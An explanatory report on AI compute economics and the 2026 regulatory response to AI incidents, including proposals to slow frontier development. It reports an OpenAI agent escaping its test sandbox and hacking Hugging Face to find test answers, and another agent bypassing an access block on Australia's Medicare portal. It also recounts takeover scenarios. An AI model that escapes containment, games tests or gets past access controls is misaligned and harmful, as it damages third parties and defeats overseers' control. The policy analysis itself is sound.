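| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
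| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had only about $20 million left of what customers paid after the costs in the last row, so investors had to cover a research compute bill of at least $1.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.8 billion left, nearly twice what it spent on computing power for training and research. It still made a small operating loss over that half-year because of other costs, such as salaries.

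Anthropic's spending on research compute grew about fivefold over the year, while its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold, so wider use didn't crowd out research spending. But the chips behind this spending had been ordered 12 to 18 months earlier, before Anthropic knew how much customers would buy. Revenue earned today mostly pays for capacity that arrives next year or later.

Anthropic also uses its models for research, and Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the filing as a plan to reach recursive self-improvement, which the company says it needs to keep up with its rivals. Outside customers support that plan mostly by paying for chips.

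### What happens if adoption disappoints

Epoch AI expects investors to wait for returns from each increase in computing power before funding the next, because they would lose far less on a tenfold increase that didn't pay off than on a thousandfold one. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

Adoption therefore affects the pace of training, because weak sales would persuade investors to delay the next step. If compute then grew half as fast, so would the time horizon in Whitfill's model. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors might not always have to wait for sales. Better benchmarks could predict a model's economic value before its release, for example. A laboratory can also devote a larger share of its existing chips to training for a year or two.

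Anthropic's behaviour fits the argument only partly. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, as its revenue surged. By November its total commitments, including leases, had reached $895.4 billion. Five of the largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. At the pace of the third quarter, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so it has committed to spending well ahead of the returns.

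The risk is that Anthropic's growth slows before the chips arrive. Its revenue grew by about 147% between the first and second quarters, but only 47% between the second and third. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), demand may be approaching saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments. Amodei has said that misjudging growth by one year could bankrupt the company. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, during a wider fall in technology shares.

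Disappointing adoption could speed up research briefly before a shortage of money slowed it down. Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity whether or not customers use it, so a fall in demand would leave spare chips that it could give to researchers. At the end of June, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for about 15 months of those five deals with no revenue.

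### Shortages of chips and power

Even a laboratory with plenty of money can't get new computing power immediately. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait for it at different scales:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
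| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Some projects go much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But if waits lengthen as Epoch AI expects, growth at the largest scales would slow considerably even without a regulatory cap. On its 2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and the longer waits would postpone this to about 2035.

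Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that the company has struggled to get enough compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips. In such a shortage, extra revenue may mainly raise the price of chips and move them from one laboratory to another. That would speed up the laboratory with the most customers, but perhaps not the industry as a whole.

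Data centres also need a connection to the electricity grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to reduce its power use when demand peaks.

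A government that wanted faster AI progress might therefore achieve more by speeding up grid connections than by removing rules on how people use AI. The same policy appeals to people who care mainly about adoption. Narayanan, who wants governments to "promote diffusion, not innovation", lists energy infrastructure among the investments that would help. Extra power for ordinary users of AI would probably also make larger training runs possible.

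### When use helps the frontier and when it competes

On any given day, a chip used to serve customers can't also be used to train a model. If Anthropic had served twice as many customers in the first half of 2026 with the same chips and at the same cost per customer, serving them would have taken about 53% of its compute spending instead of 27%, and the amount left for research and internal use would have fallen by about 40%. A rule requiring AI companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers would deliberately cut that remainder in the same way.

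Over a few years, whether wide use speeds up AI progress depends on how much customers pay beyond the cost of serving them. For each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, it had about $4.50 left after partner fees and marketing, which it could put towards research or more chips. A year earlier, it had about two cents left. Wide use speeds up frontier progress when margins are like those of 2026 and suppliers can deliver more chips. If a price war brought back the margins of early 2025, or if power ran short, serving more people would mostly take chips away from research.

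Deployment could become very wide yet contribute little to frontier research if companies mostly run free open-weight models. A company running one uses chips that a frontier laboratory might have rented, and the laboratory earns nothing from it. High demand would still help the laboratories indirectly if it persuaded chipmakers to build more factories, but those take four or five years to build.

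Narayanan also believes that use will become more important because developers have already trained on most of what the internet can teach. AI must now learn by doing, he argues, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers could instead build human-level AI in an "ivory tower". So far, laboratories have made rapid progress with simulated tasks and internal use, as Anthropic did while it withheld Mythos. But METR's evidence of that progress comes from well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to practise in a simulation. Work that depends on colleagues, customers or patients may be much harder to learn without wide deployment.

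## Incidents, public opinion and law

Governments can restrict wide deployment, and they might do so if people see AI go wrong more often as it spreads and start to demand strict rules. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times in 2026, which provides some evidence of how governments react. They have reacted very differently to similar events, and most of the rules they have adopted or planned do not limit the pace of development.

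### Two incidents that began in tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its most capable models could hack. It had relaxed their safeguards because it believed the test environment was isolated. An agent running on these models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion but did not learn until the following week that OpenAI was responsible.

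Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the attack showed more autonomy than any earlier use of a language model for hacking. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought talk of a rogue AI understated OpenAI's responsibility, since people had decided to switch off specific safeguards. Either view supports rules on how companies run such tests.

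The attack also gave supporters of wide access an argument. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need tools close to the frontier within hours, which is faster than a company can vet applicants for restricted access.

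The second incident happened a month before the first but became public after it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in Australia for an internal evaluation. When it was blocked from some information on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer, the agent bypassed the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

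The government was angrier about how OpenAI reported the breach than about the data involved. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company spotted the activity in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws.

Both incidents occurred in tests that OpenAI was running itself, with no customers involved, so neither resulted from wide deployment. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was already on sale, but customers did not have the version with reduced safeguards. A rule that covered only release or use would therefore have prevented neither incident. To prevent a repeat, a government would have to regulate what laboratories do with their models internally, and such rules are more likely to slow development.

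### How Australia and the United States responded

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach in late September, set up a taskforce and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed a crime. In November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies will have to report cyber incidents and cases where an AI system does not behave as intended. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters, adds that a new regulator will check safeguards during development and deployment, evaluate models independently and impose high penalties. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting,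 and admitted that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

Australia was preparing AI rules before it learned of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It had also banned children under 16 from social media, which Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes as a source of tension with Washington. The breach probably added reporting duties and urgency to a law that was coming anyway. Australia has no frontier developer of its own, so the law will mostly affect how foreign companies operate there.

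The US government did less about the more serious incident. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, but Congress passed neither. The main federal response was a voluntary agreement with the companies, ten weeks after the disclosure.

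The milder incident led to the stricter response, most likely because the Australian government already wanted to regulate technology companies and the Trump administration did not. Incidents seem to speed up what governments were already inclined to do, at least when the damage is small.

### The American record

For the first half of this period, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which he considers inconsistent and costly for companies. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one used federal funding to pressure states and relied on a plan for Congress to override them. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) summarises the framework that the White House published the following March. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development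 and from penalising developers when other people use their models illegally. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and their power over where companies build data centres.

California, New York and Texas passed laws on AI transparency and consumer safety, and Illinois now requires safety audits. But Colorado, one of the first two states to pass a law on the use of AI in certain applications, amended its law and postponed it until June 2026. The law covers algorithmic discrimination, so the postponement gave firms that use AI more time but did not affect the training of frontier models.

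The administration was also wary of federal rules. In May Trump postponed signing an order on the security of advanced models because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports. The version he signed on 2 June lets the government examine a new model for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Earlier drafts had set the review period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

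Ten days later the same administration imposed the strictest limit any government has placed on a frontier model. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

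This was the first known use of export controls of this kind. Although it was temporary, it shows that the US government can stop a release within a day without a new law. It may also have affected research, because the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases (quoted in LBC, 2026). The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026), so other developers could not use it to learn what they had to avoid.

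The timing also counts against the idea that incidents drive regulation. Before OpenAI disclosed either of its breaches, officials had acted on a weakness that might have led to harm.

### Bills and a voluntary accord

The most serious attempt at a federal law began on 4 June, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would block state laws on AI development for three years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this could override three existing state laws on frontier developers. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

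In July the two representatives introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research, so smaller developers would be exempt. Representative Scott Peters, who had supported the earlier draft, praised the bill for setting uniform national standards in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The three-year block on state laws comes from the June draft, not the FRONTIER Act.

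State laws that require audits and reports would not slow AI development much, because audits and reports cost a frontier laboratory very little compared with its chips. For the same reason, blocking these laws would not speed it up much. Preemption would matter more if a state such as California later tried to limit training itself, because the June draft would block such limits for three years.

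On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that each company committed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee both. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

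The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

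These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet every commitment while training models as fast as before. The accord could slow development only if monitoring proved costly or an auditor found a problem serious enough for the company to stop.

| US measure | Does it bind developers? | Effect on the pace of development |
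|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order against state laws | No | None directly; it aims to remove state rules |
| June 2026 order on early access | No | None on training; up to a month before release |
| June 2026 export directive | Yes, one company, temporarily | Stopped use of two models, including by foreign staff |
| State laws on audits and transparency | Yes | Small |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Small |
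| White House Accord | No | None unless audits lead a company to stop |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Would stop the most advanced work |

The last of these, the Sanders and Casar bill, has little chance of passing while Trump is president. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). This ban would cover much less of the industry than the original bill, but it would directly target the process that matters most in the takeoff simulations.

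Existing antitrust law works against a slowdown. The companies that signed the accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to pace development. Several company leaders say they want to slow down together, but their companies would risk liability for the agreement most likely to achieve that.

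### The 2026 elections and the veto

The elections of November 2026 made a binding federal AI law more likely, but probably not a strict one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants the AI race to slow down, says Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block legislation. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republicans, and Wiblin thinks it could probably get them.

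Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat's vote, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, which is a quarter of the party's senators and more than a fifth of its House members. Wiblin expects that any bill able to win that many votes today would be too weak to be very useful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter regulation, which he welcomes because he opposes strict rules.

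Some measures may have enough support to survive a veto. Wiblin lists stronger export controls and better protection of model weights against theft, and thinks mandatory incident reporting may also qualify. Most of these would not slow American laboratories, but one version of the security rule would. It would require companies to protect their models properly before training more powerful ones, which would amount to a pause of unknown length. Its supporters could present it as a defence against China. The idea is not far-fetched, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both already delayed training for security reasons.

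Congress can also add AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin's main suggestion for such a provision is funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress can also hold hearings without the president's consent. Legislators could make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and which safety tests they have not published. Hearings do not directly slow companies down, but they would supply the information about rivals that makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

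### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, according to polls Wiblin cites, in which 67% say this and 2% say it is advancing too slowly. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slows development. He does not give the pollster, date or sample, so the figures are best treated as approximate. The gap between 67% and 2% is too wide for sampling error to explain, but the exact wording of the question could have affected the answers.

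"Too quickly" might refer to growing capabilities, the rush of new products or the changes people notice at work. Someone who dislikes having a chatbot in every app may have no view on training runs. The question about safety rules is better evidence because it mentions slower development, which most people accept. But it leaves out how large the slowdown would be and whether China would slow down as well.

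Half of American adults use generative AI outside work, so at least some users must think it is advancing too fast, unless the polls reached very different populations. Those users might want something like the "AI summer" of the 2023 letter. Confirming this would require separate poll questions about building new models and using existing ones, and neither of Wiblin's results distinguishes between the two.

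Opinion on this scale has not produced federal law, partly because few people vote on the issue. Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans, even though he has an interest in making it seem important. Voters who cared more about other issues could have elected the same Congress without having any view on AI. Trump also opposes both pacing and binding rules, although his party's voters favour safety rules by a wide margin.

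Public opinion may have more influence in the states, where the president has no veto. State legislatures have passed most of the binding American rules on AI so far, which is also why federal preemption matters so much to companies that want fewer rules.

### Europe

The European Union has the broadest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue at its third-quarter pace would be about $2 billion.

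The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The result may depend on the AI Act's research exemption, which some lawyers argue covers internal testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the EU can regulate the sale of a model but not the kind of test that caused both of OpenAI's incidents. Otherwise, the Commission could become the first regulator with a say over how American laboratories work internally, though only because they want to sell in Europe.

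In 2025 the Commission also proposed loosening some of its digital rules, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) describe the package as a response to growing geopolitical competition. In mid-2024, just before the AI Act came into force, they surveyed European experts about the future of AI governance.

Ojanen and colleagues used a policy Delphi, which is designed to bring out disagreements among panel members. In an ordinary Delphi study, researchers question a panel in several rounds and show its members the group's answers so that opinions can converge. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 experts in total. The first-round panel had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and NGOs, five policymakers from EU institutions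 and two people from industry.

One statement was that governments would severely restrict the development and deployment of larger and more capable models within a few years because of safety concerns. Converted from percentages into people, the answers in the first round were roughly these:

| Statement | Unlikely or very unlikely | Neutral | Likely or very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 10 | 9 | 3 |
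| EU rules will hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 0 | 4 | 18 |

More panelists wanted severe restrictions than expected them. Of the 21 who rated such restrictions, ten called them desirable and five called them undesirable. More than two years later, the panel's prediction looks right, since no government has severely restricted larger models in general and the American directive covered only two models.

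The answers on innovation are weaker evidence. Only two panel members came from industry, so few would have to comply with the rules or decide where to build a company. The statement also combined two claims, so an expert who thought the rules would slow European firms without driving them abroad had no good way to say so. Both questions appeared only in the first round, so nobody revised an answer after seeing the other experts' answers. The results are therefore those of a small survey, in which each person counts for nearly five percentage points.

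The second round dealt more with policy. Four in five respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. One said that developers had promised the British government early access to models for testing and then failed to provide it, which should worry anyone counting on the White House Accord. The panel rated enforcement resources as the most important condition for keeping the AI Act effective as technology changes, ahead of the details of the law's text.

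### China

China may be moving towards stricter rules too. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

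The announcement and the essay do not have the force of law, and standards for the whole life cycle could either cover training or add paperwork that hardly affects it. But Americans who argue against regulation often assume that China will not restrain itself, and these statements make that assumption less safe than it was a year ago. A US government that wanted a joint slowdown could also use them as a starting point for negotiations.

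### Rivalry, money and the difficulty of passing laws

For now, governments are adding audit, disclosure and reporting duties while leaving laboratories free to train stronger models, and they occasionally intervene against a particular model. The result is neither of the two futures in its pure form. Strict limits on development would need much stronger political support because several forces oppose them.

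Rivalry with China has had the most visible effect in Washington. Fear of losing America's lead delayed the June order, and the version that followed was voluntary and gave the government a third of the time that earlier drafts had allowed. Policymakers can oppose regulation on these grounds without agreeing on the size of the lead, because any delay seems dangerous if it is small and regulation might spoil a success if it is large.

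The US government is also a customer. In May 2026 the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The same fact sheet lists private investment in AI infrastructure among the president's achievements. A limit on frontier training would hold back tools the military has just started to adopt and threaten investment the president takes credit for. Suppliers and lenders counting on the laboratories' spending commitments would also have reason to oppose a long cap.

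Companies lobby heavily on AI. More than 640 lobbied the federal government about it in 2024, according to National Law Review. Large developers often support some regulation, including licences for powerful models, while start-ups fear that compliance costs would bankrupt them. Companies also disagree about whether open-weight releases are safe. The largest laboratories have since asked for common safety rules, so lobbying alone can no longer explain why there is no federal law. Lobbying may still determine what the law contains, since nearly all companies would prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones.

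Legislation is slow, which favours free deployment even when nobody opposes a bill. Australia's law will reach parliament at least six months after the breach that hastened it. In six months, the time horizon of the best models nearly doubles at METR's original doubling time, and quadruples at the faster recent rates. Executive action is much quicker, as the Commerce directive showed, but a president can reverse it just as quickly, so it is a poor basis for a restriction that has to last for years.

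A worse incident could change the balance. Wiblin considers the Hugging Face attack one of the two events that did most to build support in Congress, and guesses that overriding a veto would take another shock at least as great. That shock might be an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use, or an AI that nobody can fully shut down. He expects that after a severe incident, voters could come to see interference with AI companies as good in itself, and that many legislators who know little about AI would suddenly have to vote on it. This is speculation, and the Australian case shows only that a small incident can speed up moderate rules. But if he is right, the strictest rules would also be the least carefully written. Even the AI Act, which took several years to write, seemed rushed to many people, according to one of the Delphi experts.

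## What advocates on each side expect

Many of the strongest advocates of limits on AI expect laboratories to keep racing with few rules, which is roughly what governments have allowed so far. Some opponents of limits worry that strict rules are coming. Comparing the two sides therefore requires separating what people want from what they expect to happen if nobody takes their advice, and asking how they think their policy would change the pace of progress.

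### From "AI 2027" to "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project, which ran several of the simulations of pacing rules, became famous for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future that it published in April 2025. According to the summary in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, developers have automated AI research engineers by January 2027 and run hundreds of thousands of copies of them. By June human researchers no longer contribute. By September AI does all AI research, and progress is 50 times faster than in 2025. By then the US and China are in an arms race. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

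In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2040* imagines decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo". He wants the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

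Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects progress to be too fast, and the systems' work too complex, for people to follow.

The recommended plan, Plan A, starts with chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the US and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find almost all the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. Because neither country trusts the other, the inspections have to work even if both are trying to cheat.

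From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would still train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people. They would then spend years using systems at that level, inside secured data centres, to work out how to align smarter ones.

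The plan has an end date because the group behind it also sees dangers in going too slowly. The biggest is that the agreement could collapse, as arms control treaties often have. A country that hid the other 1.5% of chips could also use them to train a dangerous military AI, which the group calculates would take somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a few hidden machines would eventually be enough. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to dangers that AI could reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

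Even this slowed-down future is extremely fast by ordinary standards. Under Plan A every person receives a yearly dividend, which grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices, equivalent to doubling every four months. James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, says in *Superintelligence soon* (2026) that the scenario's economic argument isn't great even for readers who accept the technological one, and that this makes him doubt the policies built on it. Semafor liked the optimism about growth but compared the politics to a fairy tale.

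A bigger problem may be that the inspections would start too late to prevent the takeoff they are meant to control. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, which means mid-2027 at the earliest, counting from July 2026. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to take over AI research at some point in 2027. That timing may be why Lifland now wants a pause before negotiations begin, rather than after they succeed.

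### A halt that could last for decades

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, want development to stop for much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1, which was already free to download in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

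People could still use existing models. But anyone whose chips had more total computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. The proposal combines the strictest limit on development with continued use of existing models, much like the "AI summer" of the 2023 letter.

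The treaty would also ban some research into algorithms, though Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea. They propose it because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the need would fall about 100-fold in a little over four years, enough for a training run just below the monitoring threshold to match one at today's upper limit. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. A single discovery could also bring years of such gains at once. The transformer alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work.

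They give no fixed length for the halt. Five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want a treaty that could last for decades. Governments could lift the halt once alignment researchers had years of success behind them and experts agreed that their methods worked. The advocates acknowledge that a halt would give up the American lead, lose useful applications and create powers that a government could abuse, but they think a race would concentrate power even more.

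They also doubt that smaller coalitions would gain much time. They think a pause by the US alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. The six-month estimate is close to what IFP's rule gives if distillation continues to help Chinese laboratories.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are a broader group. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. Because the statement only sets conditions, signatories did not need to agree on when superintelligence might arrive. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away could sign and give up almost nothing. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further by also pausing advanced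 development now, which would affect laboratories however distant superintelligence is.

### Why people who want limits expect a race

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist. As of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. The group presents the treaty as an end goal that governments could approach in stages. Lifland also treats failed negotiations as a serious possibility and includes a fallback plan.

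The expected speed of AI progress explains part of this pessimism. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within a year, a legislature would have to write, pass and enforce a law in less time than Australia needs to bring its bill to parliament. Selection probably explains more, because people who expect governments to step in have little reason to spend a year writing scenarios in which they don't.

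In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had not been clear about this before August 2026, and its members had made different assumptions. When the group names 2027, it is therefore forecasting what will happen if governments do not intervene, not predicting that they won't.

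Advocates of strict limits expected regulation to be weak, so the lack of strict limits so far fits their view, but it doesn't show whether such limits would work.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

In June 2026, Amodei wanted Trump's order on early access to go further and require tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He thought stronger regulation might be necessary later, and by September he was asking the industry to slow down.

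Amodei was persuaded because AI had started to speed up its own development across the industry, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had, he thought, behaved like a fanatically devoted group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability that this will happen.

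Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly an employee's access and check whether the company does what it promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards while governments work on laws, and he wants the US to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China so that the US keeps its lead during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

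In November Amodei outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei says states could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Amodei expects progress would still seem fast under his plan. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period in his best-known proposal would not add that much time. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, a wait delays later milestones by roughly one to two times its length. If that relationship holds for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of six months to a year. Most of the extra time would have to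 come from the agency's power to extend the wait or from some other limit.

Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, he believes developers can build AI safely, and the benefits are large. Elsewhere he has predicted cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused too, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

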